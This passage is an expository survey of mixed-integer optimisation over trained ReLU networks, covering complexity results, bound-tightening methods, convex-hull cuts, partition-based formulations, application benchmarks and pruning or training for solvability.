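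A clique is a set of nodes in which every two share an edge. In the version used here, every node has one of $k$ colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. The network has one input per colour, whose value selects a node. Each node has a whole-number code, chosen from a set such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which every pair has a different sum, so the sum of two codes identifies the pair of nodes. The network adds up to 1 for each input at or near the code of a node with the right colour, and up to 1 for each pair of inputs whose sum is at or near the sum of the codes of two nodes that share an edge. These additions are narrow spikes around the codes and sums, and each spike takes three neurons. With three colours, the maximum is 6 if the graph contains the required triangle and at most 5 otherwise.

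It is also NP-hard to guarantee a solution that reaches even a fixed fraction of the maximum, however small. If depth is unlimited, deciding whether the output can be positive is NP-hard even for a network with a single input.

### Which lower bounds survived October 2026

Each of these hardness results depends on an unproved assumption. An OpenAI preprint refuted one of these assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), in October 2026. ETH stated that no algorithm solves 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with $n$ true-or-false variables, in $2^{o(n)}$ time, that is, with an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$.

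| Result for ReLU networks | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Listing regions takes polynomial time when inputs and layers are fixed in number | none | proved |
| No polynomial-time algorithm exists, even for one hidden layer | P ≠ NP | assumption open |
| No algorithm runs in time $\rho(d)\cdot N^c$, even for one hidden layer | FPT ≠ W[1] | assumption open |
| No algorithm runs in time $\rho(d)\cdot N^{o(d)}$, so listing regions is close to the best possible | ETH | assumption refuted |

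FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems, and W[1] is a larger class that includes the problem of finding a clique of size $k$. Froese and colleagues also show that each additional hidden layer raises the problem by at least one level in a hierarchy of classes that begins with W[1].

The last lower bound in the table may still be true, but its proof relied on the ETH, which has been refuted. The ETH would have implied both FPT ≠ W[1] and P ≠ NP, so its refutation removes one reason to believe each of them without disproving either. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, shows that some bounds once based on the ETH also follow from FPT ≠ W[1]. Molter's seven new proofs cover graph problems and set systems, not neural networks. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) cites work on a possible replacement for the ETH, the "$k\times k$ Clique Hypothesis".

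None of this makes a MILP solver faster. The proofs by Froese and colleagues show that a fast algorithm for networks would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, but a fast algorithm for 3-SAT might not give one for networks. One can translate a network problem into 3-SAT, but the formula needs variables for the arithmetic on the weights, so it can have far more variables than the network has neurons. Even if the exponent in the 3-SAT algorithm's running time grows slightly more slowly than the number of variables, it can still be larger than the number of neurons. A $2^{o(n)}$ bound also describes growth for very large $n$, so it gives little information about the problems people solve today.

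NP-hardness is also a limited guide in practice because it describes the worst case. Unless P = NP, no method is fast for every network, but a method may still be fast for a particular trained network.

### Sizes solved in recent applications

Three recent applications show what solvers can handle. In the routing problem, several roads connect each pair of locations, and the driver picks one after seeing the traffic. The network estimates the expected cost of these later choices for any tour. Chou and colleagues tested only layers of 8 or 16 neurons, because larger ones would have made the MILP take too long to solve. On traffic not used in planning, the resulting tours cost at most 0.41% more on average than those from a full model of the traffic scenarios, and often less.

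This is weak evidence about how large a network is needed for routing. In this formulation, the best road between two locations does not depend on the rest of the tour, so the expected cost is a sum of separate costs for each leg, which is a linear function of the inputs. One could calculate those costs directly, without a network.

Unit commitment means deciding in advance which power generators to run. In *Neural Two-Stage Stochastic Optimization for Solving Unit Commitment Problem*, Shao, Qin and Yu (2025) train a network to estimate the expected operating cost over many demand scenarios. A second network condenses the scenarios into a few numbers before the optimisation starts. These numbers enter the MILP as constants, so the size of the MILP does not depend on the number of scenarios.

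On the largest system, with 118 buses (connection points in the grid) and 100 scenarios, the embedded network gave a schedule in 18.3 seconds. Gurobi took 1,724 seconds to find one of the same quality from the original equations. With only ten scenarios, the embedded network was slower, taking 16.9 seconds compared with 14.5 for the original equations.

The third application is a bilevel problem, in which one decision-maker must anticipate another's best response. A leader blocks some items within a budget, and a follower then packs the most valuable selection it can from the rest. *Graph4BiLO* (Elrefaei, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph neural network to predict the follower's profit, which the leader wants to minimise. With $n$ items the graph has $3n+1$ nodes, and each of the network's three layers computes 32 ReLUs per node, for a total of $96(3n+1)$.

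| Problem | ReLUs | Decisions that enter the network | Solver or time limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, 56 locations | 32 | 3,080 binary | Gurobi 12.0.1 | solved, in nearly the same time for 3 to 100 scenarios |
| Routing, 105 locations | 24 or 32 | 10,920 binary | Gurobi 12.0.1 | the same |
| Unit commitment, 5 buses | 128 | on/off state of each generator in each period | Gurobi 11 | 0.06 to 0.08 s |
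| Unit commitment, 30 buses | 128 | as above | Gurobi 11 | 0.28 to 0.38 s |
| Unit commitment, 118 buses | 448 | as above | Gurobi 11 | 16.5 to 20.6 s |
| Blocking items, 20 items | 5,856 | 20 binary | limit of 3,600 s | 29.5 s |
| Blocking items, 40 items | 11,616 | 40 binary | limit of 3,600 s | 1,049 s |
| Blocking items, 60 to 100 items | 17,376 to 28,896 | 60 to 100 binary | limit of 3,600 s | limit reached |

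Going from 20 to 40 items doubles the number of ReLUs but multiplies the solving time by about 36. The solver's decisions were good even when it reached its time limit. With 100 items, the follower's average profit was 2.66, compared with 2.62 for Neur2BiLO, an existing method with a much smaller network that took only about 0.15 seconds. The graph network's advantage is that one trained model works for every number of items, whereas Neur2BiLO used a separate model for each size.

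### Why no neuron count marks the limit

The solver handled 5,856 ReLUs in half a minute in the bilevel problem, whereas Fischetti and Jo's early model ran out of time in most runs on an image network with 70 hidden neurons. Newer software and hardware explain part of the difference, but the inputs also matter. With 20 binary inputs there are only about a million possible decisions, each of which determines the state of every neuron, so one could run the network on all of them. The number rises to about $10^{18}$ with 60 items. An image has hundreds of continuous pixels, so a layer of a few dozen neurons may be able to take on every activation pattern.

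Solving time also depends on the rest of the decision problem. The unit commitment networks for 5 and 30 buses have the same two layers of 64 neurons, but with 100 scenarios the 30-bus problem took nearly five times as long to solve. Extra constraints can slow the solver down. When Shao and colleagues restricted the search to schedules close to a reference schedule, the 118-bus problem took 25.2 seconds instead of 18.6, although there were fewer schedules to choose from.

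Elrefaei and colleagues also varied the architecture while keeping the problem at 20 items. They reduced the network to four ReLUs per node in each layer and changed the number of message-passing layers, in which each node combines its values with those of its neighbours. They also tested the effect of removing the final layer, which gives every node a summary of the whole graph. Their formula gives the number of ReLUs in each version:

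| Message-passing layers | Summary layer | ReLUs | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 488 | 0.28 s |
| 2 | yes | 732 | 3.20 s |
| 3 | yes | 976 | 4.30 s |
| 4 | yes | 1,220 | 3.49 s |
| 4 | no | 976 | 1.42 s |

Two of these networks have 976 ReLUs, but one took three times as long to solve as the other. The summary layer is a likely reason, because each of its neurons depends on averages over the entire graph. Adding a second message-passing layer increased the number of ReLUs by half and the solving time more than elevenfold. The largest network took less time to solve than the one before it, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

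General claims about how network size affects solving time therefore need care. Shao and colleagues write that OMLT can solve problems with up to a thousand ReLUs in a few seconds, but their own network with 448 ReLUs took at least 16.5 seconds. They expect that systems with more than 10,000 generating units could need over 20,000 neurons, and they consider this a serious challenge for current solvers.

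Two figures available before the search begins are better indicators of solving time than the neuron count: the number of neurons that remain unstable after the solver has computed its bounds, and the gap between the first relaxation's optimum and the best solution known at that point. A network with thousands of neurons can be easier to optimise over than one with a hundred if nearly all the neurons in the larger network are stable and none in the smaller one are.

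## Tighter bounds and stronger constraints

For the controller with two power levels under the circuit limit $a_1+a_2\le1.2$, the LP relaxation's optimum is 1.80 and the true optimum is 1.00. Proving tighter pre-activation bounds $L$ and $U$ can narrow this gap without changing the network, because it reduces the big-M constants and may show that some neurons are stable. Adding constraints that describe each neuron more accurately than the big-M form does can also narrow the gap.

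### Four ways to compute bounds

We can compare the methods on the controller without its circuit limit, adding the earlier second-layer neuron $h_3=\max(0,\,3h_1+h_2-1.6)$, which is never active. To prove that it is never active, a method must find an upper bound of at most zero on the neuron's pre-activation $g_3$.

Interval arithmetic is the cheapest method. Suppose that a neuron has bias $b$ and that its input $x_i$, with weight $w_i$, lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The smallest and largest values of the product $w_ix_i$ are

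$$p_i=\min(w_il_i,\,w_iu_i),\qquad q_i=\max(w_il_i,\,w_iu_i),$$

and the neuron's bounds are

$$L=b+\sum_ip_i,\qquad U=b+\sum_iq_i .$$

The neuron's output then lies between $\max(0,L)$ and $\max(0,U)$, and these limits become the input bounds for the next layer. In the first layer the bounds are exact if the inputs can vary independently, because all the products of weights and inputs can reach their extremes together. In later layers the products usually can't do this, so the bounds are usually wider than necessary. Passing limits forward in this way gives the earlier bound of 0.9 for the third neuron.

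Linear bound propagation tracks how neurons depend on the same inputs. It places each unstable neuron's output between the straight-line upper limit of its LP relaxation and a lower line $h\ge\alpha g$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It then substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until the bound is a linear function of the network's inputs. The controller's upper limits, $h_1\le0.25(a_1+a_2)$ and $h_2\le0.5(1+a_1-a_2)$, give $g_3\le1.25a_1+0.25a_2-1.1$, which is at most 0.4. CROWN, a widely used version of the method, sets each $\alpha$ to 0 or 1. The later α-CROWN adjusts these values by gradient descent.

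The third method solves two linear programs per neuron, one to maximise and one to minimise the neuron's pre-activation over the LP relaxation of the earlier layers. The resulting bounds are at least as tight as those from linear bound propagation, and α-CROWN reaches the same bounds if its slopes converge to the best values. A network with two layers of 1,000 neurons needs up to 4,000 linear programs. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) notes that this computation scales badly to deep and large networks.

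The tightest bounds come from solving the same problems with the binary variables intact, as MILPs.

| Method | Work per neuron | Upper bound on $g_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | one pass over its incoming weights | 0.9 |
| Linear bound propagation | substitution back through the earlier layers | 0.4 |
| Linear programs | two LPs | 0.4 |
| MILPs | two MILPs | −0.1 |

Only the MILP proves that the neuron is stable. But a MILP for a neuron in the last hidden layer contains all the earlier layers, so it can be about as hard as the original problem. Computing these exact bounds is NP-hard, as Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) point out in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*.

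Two things make the slower methods more practical. A bounding MILP that runs out of time still gives a valid bound on the pre-activation, namely the solver's own bound at that point. The problems within a layer are also independent, so a computer with many cores can solve them in parallel, whereas branch and bound itself is much harder to parallelise.

### When the extra effort pays

The clearest measurements come from Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*. They trained networks to imitate a model predictive controller, which chooses each action by optimising over a forecast. They then asked how far the controlled system could move in a given direction within four steps. The MILP for this question contains four copies of the network in sequence, so a network with six layers of 10 neurons becomes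 a chain of 24 layers. They tested 100 such networks, with a limit of one hour for the final MILP:

| Bounding method | Average relaxation gap | Bounding time | Solving time | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2,217,424% | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 |
| CROWN | 463,992% | 1.4 s | 933 s | 73 |
| α-CROWN | 8,302% | 65 s | 572 s | 82 |
| Linear programs | 5,016% | 9.4 s | 423 s | 86 |
| MILPs | 40% | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 100 |

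The solving times are averages over the problems that every method solved. On those problems, linear programs had the lowest total time for a single question, about 430 seconds compared with 1,130 for MILP bounds. But the bounds don't depend on the direction, so one can reuse them for further questions about the same network. With reuse, MILP bounds take less total time from the third question onwards. For networks with a single layer of 60 neurons, where the final MILP was much easier, it would take about 12 questions for MILP bounds to save time.

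In a second test, Sosnin and Tsay looked for the largest difference between the network and the controller it imitates, a problem that involves only one copy of the network. They recommend the tightest bounds available here, because even MILP bounds took an average of 5.5 seconds to compute for the six-layer networks, while the final problem took around 15 minutes or more. But the benefit was modest. Solving time fell from 1,238 to 885 seconds, and the number of problems solved rose from 67 to 73. Most of the difficulty came from encoding the original controller, which tighter bounds on the network do not simplify.

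Badilla and colleagues compared bounds on networks that classify handwritten digits. LP bounds were usually close to the exact ones. In the worst case, which occurred in a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, they were twice as large. The difference grew exponentially from layer to layer. The researchers then used the bounds to look for small image changes that alter the classification. For shallow networks, even very crude bounds worked as well as the others. These were looser than those from interval arithmetic because they used one common limit for a whole layer. For the deepest networks, MILP bounds worked best. LP bounds did best overall, and the researchers suggest using them as a rule of thumb.

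With two layers of 800 neurons, LP bounds did better than MILP bounds. Tighter bounds can't weaken the relaxation, and there were only ten test problems per configuration, so this is probably due to chance in the solver's search. The comparison also left out the time spent computing the bounds, which favours the MILP bounds.

LP bounds can shorten solving time while barely increasing the number of problems solved. In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) minimised the output of 1,080 networks with two inputs and up to ten hidden layers. Compared with interval arithmetic, LP bounds nearly halved the average distance between $L$ and $U$ and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. On problems that Gurobi solved with both kinds of bounds, solving time fell by 43%, but the number solved within five minutes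 rose only from 911 to 912.

The same study shows that the distance between $L$ and $U$ can be a misleading measure of progress. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. Plate and colleagues chose these numbers to make the weights small, which reduced the average distance between the bounds by 61% but solving time by only 6%. The rescaling shrinks the neuron's output along with its bounds, so the relaxation allows the same network outputs as before. The number of stable neurons and the relaxation's optimum are better measures.

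A controller that solves a new MILP at every step can reuse bounds that hold for every state. These are computed only once, so there may be time to obtain them by solving MILPs. Bounds for the current state are tighter, but they must be computed before each decision, which may leave time only for interval arithmetic or linear bound propagation.

### Operating constraints belong in the bounding step

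A trained network is usually part of a larger problem with its own constraints. Grimstad and Andersson (2019) note in *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* that these constraints may tighten the bounds and that bounding procedures should therefore include them.

The controller shows how much this can matter. For neuron 1, interval arithmetic gives the upper bound 0.5 with or without the circuit limit, because each power level on its own can still be anywhere between 0 and 1. A linear program that includes the limit gives

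$$\max\{a_1+a_2-1.5\;:\;a_1+a_2\le1.2,\;0\le a_1,a_2\le1\}=-0.3 .$$

The neuron is therefore always inactive, so $h_1=0$ and $z_1$ disappears from the problem. Only the second neuron remains, and its relaxed limit is $h_2\le(1+a_1-a_2)/2$. The relaxation's optimum falls from 1.80 to 1.00, which is the true optimum. Its solution is the correct action $(1,0)$ with $z_2=1$, so the solver no longer needs to branch.

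This hardly saves any work in such a small problem. Computing upper and lower bounds for both neurons takes four linear programs, and branch and bound needed only three or five. The savings come in larger networks, where each stable neuron removes a binary variable that the solver might otherwise have to split on in many branches.

Limits on the network's output can also tighten bounds, but their effect has to travel backwards through the network. Suppose the controller must also achieve $y\ge0.8$. With neuron 1 inactive, $h_2$ must be at least 0.8. In the relaxation, this requires $(1+g_2)/2\ge0.8$, so $g_2$ is at least 0.6. Neuron 2 is therefore always active, and the problem becomes an ordinary linear program. Forward interval arithmetic can't find this bound. Grimstad and Andersson argue that the backward effect is generally much weaker than the forward one, so they still process the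 layers from input to output.

Bounds that rely on a constraint are valid only while that constraint holds. If an engineer raises the circuit limit to 1.6 but keeps the old bounds, the MILP still treats neuron 1 as always inactive. For total powers between 1.5 and 1.6, it then either gives the wrong model output or excludes the action, depending on how the modeller removed the neuron. Similarly, the controller must not reuse bounds computed for one measured state in another.

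### The convex hull of one neuron

Even with the best possible bounds, the big-M constraints can be looser than necessary. The convex hull of a set, which consists of all weighted averages of the set's points, is the smallest convex set that contains it. Since linear constraints define a convex set, no linear relaxation of a neuron can be tighter than the convex hull of its graph.

In terms of $g$ and $h$ alone, the big-M relaxation is already the convex hull. But a neuron usually has several inputs, and different inputs can give the same $g$. For neuron 1, the actions $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and $(1,0)$ both give $g_1=-0.5$, so the big-M relaxation allows the same outputs for both, up to $(a_1+a_2)/4=0.25$. At $(0.5,\,0.5)$ every convex relaxation must allow this value, because the point is halfway between $(0,0)$, where the output is 0, and $(1,1)$, where it is 0.5. But $(1,0)$ is a corner of the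 square of actions and not an average of other points in it, so the convex hull allows only the true output there, which is 0. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) use the same neuron in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* to show the weakness of big-M.

Over the full square, the upper limits of the two hulls follow from the outputs at the corners. Neuron 1 outputs 0.5 at $(1,1)$ and 0 at the other three corners, and neuron 2 outputs 1 at $(1,0)$ and 0 elsewhere. This gives

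$$h_1\le0.5\min(a_1,a_2),\qquad h_2\le\min(a_1,\,1-a_2).$$

Replacing the big-M limits with these, while keeping the original bounds, gives the relaxation an optimum of 1.30 under the circuit limit, at $(0.6,\,0.6)$. This reduces the gap from 0.80 to 0.30.

The difference can be much larger when a neuron has more inputs. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a neuron that adds up its inputs, each between $-1$ and 1. If it has ten inputs that alternate between 1 and $-1$, their sum and the output are both 0. The convex hull allows only 0, but the big-M relaxation allows any output up to 5.

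### Adding only the inequalities that matter

One way to write the hull as linear constraints is to give each neuron its own copy of its inputs. This extended formulation is exact but large: a layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each would need a million additional variables. Anderson and colleagues found a description without extra variables. For every subset $I$ of the neuron's inputs, it contains the inequality

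$$h\;\le\;\sum_{i\in I}\big(w_ix_i-p_i(1-z)\big)+\Big(b+\sum_{i\notin I}q_i\Big)z,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are again the smallest and largest values of $w_ix_i$. If $I$ contains every input, this is the big-M constraint $h\le g-L(1-z)$. If $I$ is empty, it is $h\le Uz$. All the other subsets are new, and together with $h\ge g$ and $h\ge0$ they give the tightest relaxation possible for a single neuron whose inputs lie in a box.

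A neuron with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small image, has $2^{784}$ such inequalities, or about $10^{236}$, which is too many for any solver to store. The solver can instead start with the big-M constraints, solve the relaxation and then add an inequality that the solution violates. Constraints added in this way are called cutting planes, or cuts. To find the most violated one, the solver compares $w_ix_i-p_i(1-z)$ with $q_iz$ for each input, and includes the input in $I$ if the first value is smaller. This takes a single pass over the inputs, so the time grows only linearly with their number.

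In the big-M relaxation of the controller, the solution is $a=(1,\,0.2)$ with $h_1=0.3$ and $z_1=0.6$. For $a_1$ the two values are 1 and 0.6, so it stays out of $I$. For $a_2$ they are 0.2 and 0.6, so it goes in. The resulting cut is

$$h_1\le a_2-0.5z_1 .$$

The cut's right-hand side is $-0.1$ at the current solution, so it rules out $h_1=0.3$. Adding it lowers the relaxation's optimum from 1.80 to 1.40. The same test on neuron 2 then gives $h_2\le1-a_2$, which lowers the optimum to 1.30, the same value as with the full hulls.

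Anderson and colleagues tested the cuts on 100 verification problems for each of two digit classifiers. Both had 692 ReLUs, but training had pushed the weights of one towards zero, which made more of its neurons stable. The times are averages (shifted geometric means) with a limit of 1,800 seconds:

| Formulation | Standard training | Training towards small weights |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M with hull cuts | 174 s | 9 s |
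| Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Big-M without cuts | 1,800 s | 1,646 s |
| Extended formulation | 890 s | 1,120 s |

The cuts made the solver about seven times as fast on the first network and 47 times as fast on the second. The extended formulation has an equally tight relaxation for each neuron, but it was slower than big-M with hull cuts on both networks and slower than ordinary big-M on the second. A tight relaxation helps less if each linear program takes much longer to solve.

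### Why exact hulls still leave a gap

The hulls of the two neurons are exact, but the relaxation's optimum of 1.30 is still above the true value of 1.00, partly because the relaxation treats each neuron separately. At $(0.6,\,0.6)$, the value $h_1=0.3$ comes from averaging the actions $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The value $h_2=0.4$ requires a different average, with weights of 0.4 on $(1,0)$, 0.4 on $(0,1)$ and 0.2 on $(1,1)$. No single average gives both values. A convex hull of the two neurons together would lower the bound to 1.10.

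The remaining 0.10 arises because the hulls cover the whole square, including actions that the circuit limit forbids. If they covered only the allowed actions, $h_1$ would have to be zero and the bound would be 1.00. One linear program in the bounding step had the same effect, so in this example including the safety limit tightens the bound more than using the strongest description of each neuron.

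In deeper networks, the inequalities also ignore the dependence between the outputs of an earlier layer, as interval arithmetic does. The convex hull of the entire network under all the constraints would remove every such error, and one linear program would then solve the problem. Finding that hull is therefore, in general, as hard as the original problem.

Stronger constraints can also improve the bounds. Without the circuit limit, the hull inequalities lower the relaxation's maximum of $3h_1+h_2$ from 2.0 to 1.5, so linear programs that include them give $g_3\le-0.1$ instead of $g_3\le0.4$. This proves, without solving any MILP, that the third neuron is stable.

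### Splitting a neuron's inputs into groups

Partition-based formulations are a compromise between big-M and the full hull. Kronqvist, Misener and Tsay developed the idea in *Between Steps* (2021) for constraints that offer a choice between alternatives. Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues adapted it to ReLU networks in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (2021). Their formulation divides a neuron's inputs into $N$ groups and forms the hull over the groups' weighted sums instead of the individual inputs.

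Let $r_n$ be the weighted sum of group $n$, with bounds $L_n\le r_n\le U_n$. Each group has one additional variable $v_n$, which equals $r_n$ when the neuron is active and zero when it is inactive:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&h=\sum_nv_n+bz,\qquad h\ge0,\qquad \sum_n(r_n-v_n)+b(1-z)\le0,\\
&L_nz\le v_n\le U_nz,\qquad L_n(1-z)\le r_n-v_n\le U_n(1-z)\quad\text{for every } n .
\end{aligned}
$$

When $z=1$, the last constraint forces $v_n=r_n$, so $h=g$. When $z=0$, every $v_n$ is zero, so $h=0$ and the remaining constraint requires $g\le0$.

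One group gives a relaxation as weak as big-M, and one group per input gives the full hull. With an intermediate number of groups, $N$, the formulation has the same effect as choosing in advance the $2^N$ hull inequalities in which each group is entirely inside or entirely outside $I$. Each neuron in the controller has only two inputs, so two groups give the full hull and the bound of 1.30.

Tsay and colleagues recommend sorting the inputs by weight and grouping those with similar weights. If a group contains weights of 1 and 100, the large weight dominates the sum, and the constraint barely restricts the other input. In their tests, random groups and deliberately uneven ones did worse, and with LP bounds even big-M outperformed them.

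They tested the formulations on classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The tasks were to find the image change that most favours a given wrong label, to verify that no small change alters the classification, and to find the smallest change that does. This selection from their results gives the number of problems solved within an hour:

| Task | Network | Big-M | Two groups | Four groups |
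|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst change | MNIST, two layers of 100 | 38 | 59 | 48 |
| Worst change | CIFAR-10, two layers of 100 | 62 | 69 | 85 |
| Verification | MNIST, smaller convolutional network | 30 | 52 | 42 |
| Verification | CIFAR-10, larger convolutional network | 40 | 72 | 35 |
| Smallest change | MNIST, two layers of 50 | 52 | 93 | 89 |

In all 19 reported settings, the partition-based formulation with two groups solved at least as many problems as big-M and took less time on average. More groups did not always help. On the CIFAR-10 network with two layers of 100 neurons, performance began to decline at about seven groups. Anderson and colleagues' cuts improved big-M when they were added at some frequencies, but the partition-based formulations still did better.

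Groups can also help when used only in the bounding step. In Sosnin and Tsay's four-step problem with six-layer networks, linear programs with four groups per neuron took 85 seconds instead of 9.4, but the final MILP's average solving time fell from 423 to 272 seconds, and the number of problems solved rose from 86 to 96.

### When plain big-M is still the better choice

Big-M has the smallest linear programs, and Kronqvist and colleagues explain that this can make up for having to examine more branches, most likely on easy problems, where the search is short. For an MNIST network with two layers of 50 neurons and small image changes, big-M solved all 100 problems, taking 58 seconds on average. The formulation with four groups took 84 seconds and the one with two groups took 43, so the evidence for big-M is stronger against the larger formulations than against the smallest one.

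Stronger formulations also help little once good bounds have made most neurons stable, because they affect only the unstable ones. This is common when the decision can vary only within a narrow range, as is often true for a controller with a known state and tight operating limits. It then makes sense to compute LP bounds with all the constraints first, and to consider cuts or groups only if the relaxation gap remains large.

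Nearly all the evidence for cuts and groups comes from verifying image classifiers, where neurons have many inputs and the problems have few other constraints. These techniques can help less in the first layer of a Q-network with only a few action variables, because the convex hull differs from big-M only if a neuron has at least two varying inputs. They can still help in later layers, which take input from many neurons.

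Big-M is more convenient to implement than hull cuts because existing packages can write its constraints automatically, whereas hull cuts need code that runs during the solver's search. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) notes that big-M remains popular because it is simple. The paper also points out that computing tighter bounds for a finished network has limited effect because training has already determined how many neurons are unstable and how loose the relaxation is.

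## Choosing and training a network that the solver can handle

Tighter bounds and stronger constraints help with an existing network, but anyone who can still choose or train the network can avoid much of the difficulty.

The simplest alternatives to a neural network are linear regression and regression trees. Fang and Serra advise fitting at least a linear regression first and checking both its predictions and the decisions it leads to. A linear regression adds one equality to the MILP and no binary variables. A regression tree, which sorts inputs into groups by thresholds and predicts one constant per group, needs roughly one binary variable per group. Both models have weaknesses, however. With a linear model of advertising revenue, the solver spends up to the limit on the channel with the highest coefficient, then on the next, until the budget runs out. A tree predicts the same value for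 every plan in a group, so the solver has no reason to prefer one of them over another.

If the problem requires a network, it helps to reduce the number of inputs, because fewer inputs mean fewer linear regions. Fang and Serra suggest dropping one of two highly correlated inputs, and they are less wary of large networks when there are few inputs. Only inputs that the decision can change count here, since the others enter as constants. Dropping a correlated input can cause problems if both inputs are decisions. For example, two budgets that always rose together in the past can still be set separately in future, and a network that includes only one of them can't be used to choose the other.

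As for neurons, Fang and Serra expect solving time to limit their number well before overfitting or the cost of training does.

### Why the most accurate network may not give the best decision

Suppose that a network's predictions are within $\varepsilon$ of the true value for every allowed decision, and that the solver runs out of time with a decision whose predicted value is $\delta$ below the network's maximum. The true value of that decision is then at most

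$$2\varepsilon+\delta$$

below the best possible. The network may overestimate the chosen decision by $\varepsilon$ and underestimate the best one by $\varepsilon$, and the unfinished search adds $\delta$. A large network with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10$ guarantees a loss of at most 12. A smaller one with $\varepsilon=3$, solved to optimality, guarantees a loss of at most 6.

Standard training minimises the average squared error over the data, not $\varepsilon$, so a network can have a low average error and still be wrong near the best decision.

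### The advertising case study

Fang and Serra measured these effects on their advertising problem. They invented the revenue formula, so they could calculate what each recommended plan would really earn. They generated 10,000 observations with random spending and used 80% of them for training. Every network had two hidden layers of equal width, from 10 to 1,000 neurons. They used 19 widths, ten random starting points and ten pruning rates from 0 to 90%, which gave 1,900 networks. For each network, Gurobi searched for the plan with the highest predicted revenue under a budget of 500, stopping at a gap of 1% or after 1,000 seconds.

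They first compared the 190 combinations of width and pruning rate by number of weights and by average error on the held-out data. On 34 of these, which form the efficient frontier, no other combination improved one measure without worsening the other. The right amount of pruning depended on the width:

- With 10 neurons per layer, any pruning reduced accuracy.
- With 20 to 100, moderate pruning improved accuracy slightly, and the frontier included some rates between 20% and 60%.
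- With 500 to 1,000, pruning improved accuracy markedly, and only rates of 80% and 90% were on the frontier.

The largest unpruned networks had almost ten times as many weights as any network on the frontier but were only about as accurate as small ones.

Along the frontier, larger networks led to plans with higher true revenue, and their predictions for those plans were less inflated. These gains levelled off while solving time kept rising. Of the 156 combinations off the frontier, 104 gave lower true revenue than the frontier at the same number of weights, only 15 gave higher, and the other 37 had sizes outside the frontier's range.

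Accuracy was a good but imperfect guide to the quality of the plan. The correlation between the logarithm of the error and true revenue was $-0.95$ on the frontier and $-0.79$ over all the combinations plotted. One reason may be that, in the revenue formula, spending on the first social media platform works best at around 30 and contributes nothing above 60, although the data include spending up to 300. Under this formula, the best plan uses the platform and spends about 26 on it. Only about 4% of the observations use the platform with spending below 60, so a network can miss the peak with little effect on its average error.

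In a real application, the true revenue of a plan is unknown beforehand, but the network's predicted optimum is always available. In this study, that prediction fell slowly towards the true value as the networks grew. Fang and Serra suggest using this trend to guess whether an even larger network would help.

The study covers one synthetic problem with one budget, and it fixes the competitor's spending and the other outside quantities at their averages. Its running times are probably longer than they would be today, because it used Gurobi 9.5.2, which is several major versions old, on a single thread. The 1% tolerance also makes some comparisons less certain, since 1% of the best possible revenue of about 3,390 is about 34, and the best plan with the second platform earns only about 46 less than the best plan overall.

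### Magnitude pruning and fine-tuning

Magnitude pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. Fine-tuning then briefly continues training with those weights held at zero, so the others can compensate. In the advertising study, the original training took up to 1,000 passes through the data and fine-tuning up to 200.

Large networks are easier to train than small ones, which is a reason to train a large network and then delete most of it. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (Pham, Ren and colleagues, 2025) explains that extra neurons make the training error a smoother function of the weights and that many of the resulting weights are redundant. In a large enough network, one can often remove half the weights and recover the original accuracy.

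Removing individual weights, called unstructured pruning, leaves the number of binary variables unchanged unless it makes neurons stable. But pruning 80% of the weights reduces the largest advertising networks from about a million weights to about 203,000, so each linear program in the search takes less arithmetic. Interval bounds can also become narrower, since a deleted weight adds nothing to their width. Pham and colleagues cite an early planning study by Say and colleagues in which removing about 20% of the weights already shortened solving times significantly.

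Structured pruning removes whole neurons and their binary variables. This does more for the solver per weight removed, but accuracy suffers sooner.

### A pruned network as a stand-in for the original

Sometimes the network is given and nobody may change it, for example when the question is whether that particular network misreads slightly altered images. Pruning can still help to find good solutions. Pham and colleagues embed a pruned copy in the MILP and use the original to judge the results:

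1. Prune the original network and start solving the MILP with the pruned copy.
2. Whenever the solver finds a feasible solution, run the original network on it.
3. Keep the solution that scores best on the original. In the image problem, stop as soon as one makes the original network prefer the wrong label.

They tested this on 160 image problems with networks of two or four layers of 32 or 64 neurons. Each network had 40 pruned versions, which differed in the pruning rate (30% to 95%), whether the method removed weights or neurons, whether it chose them by size or at random, and whether fine-tuning followed. Removing individual weights by size worked best. Within the time limit of 300 seconds, the approach found better solutions than optimising over the original network directly, especially when they skipped fine-tuning, even though the pruned network then predicts less well.

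This may be because fine-tuning refits the pruned network to the data rather than to the original network. An altered image fools the original network by triggering that network's mistakes, and a pruned copy is more likely to keep those mistakes if its remaining weights are unchanged.

The solver's bound applies only to the pruned copy, so a harmful image may still exist for the original network even if the search finds none.

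### Penalties that make the network easier to optimise

Training can also aim directly at a network that suits the solver. Tsay adds a penalty $R$ to the usual training objective, which becomes the mean squared error plus $\lambda R$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy training may give up for an easier MILP. For a network with $N$ hidden neurons, the three main penalties are

$$R_{\text{width}}=\frac1N\sum_j(U_j-L_j),$$

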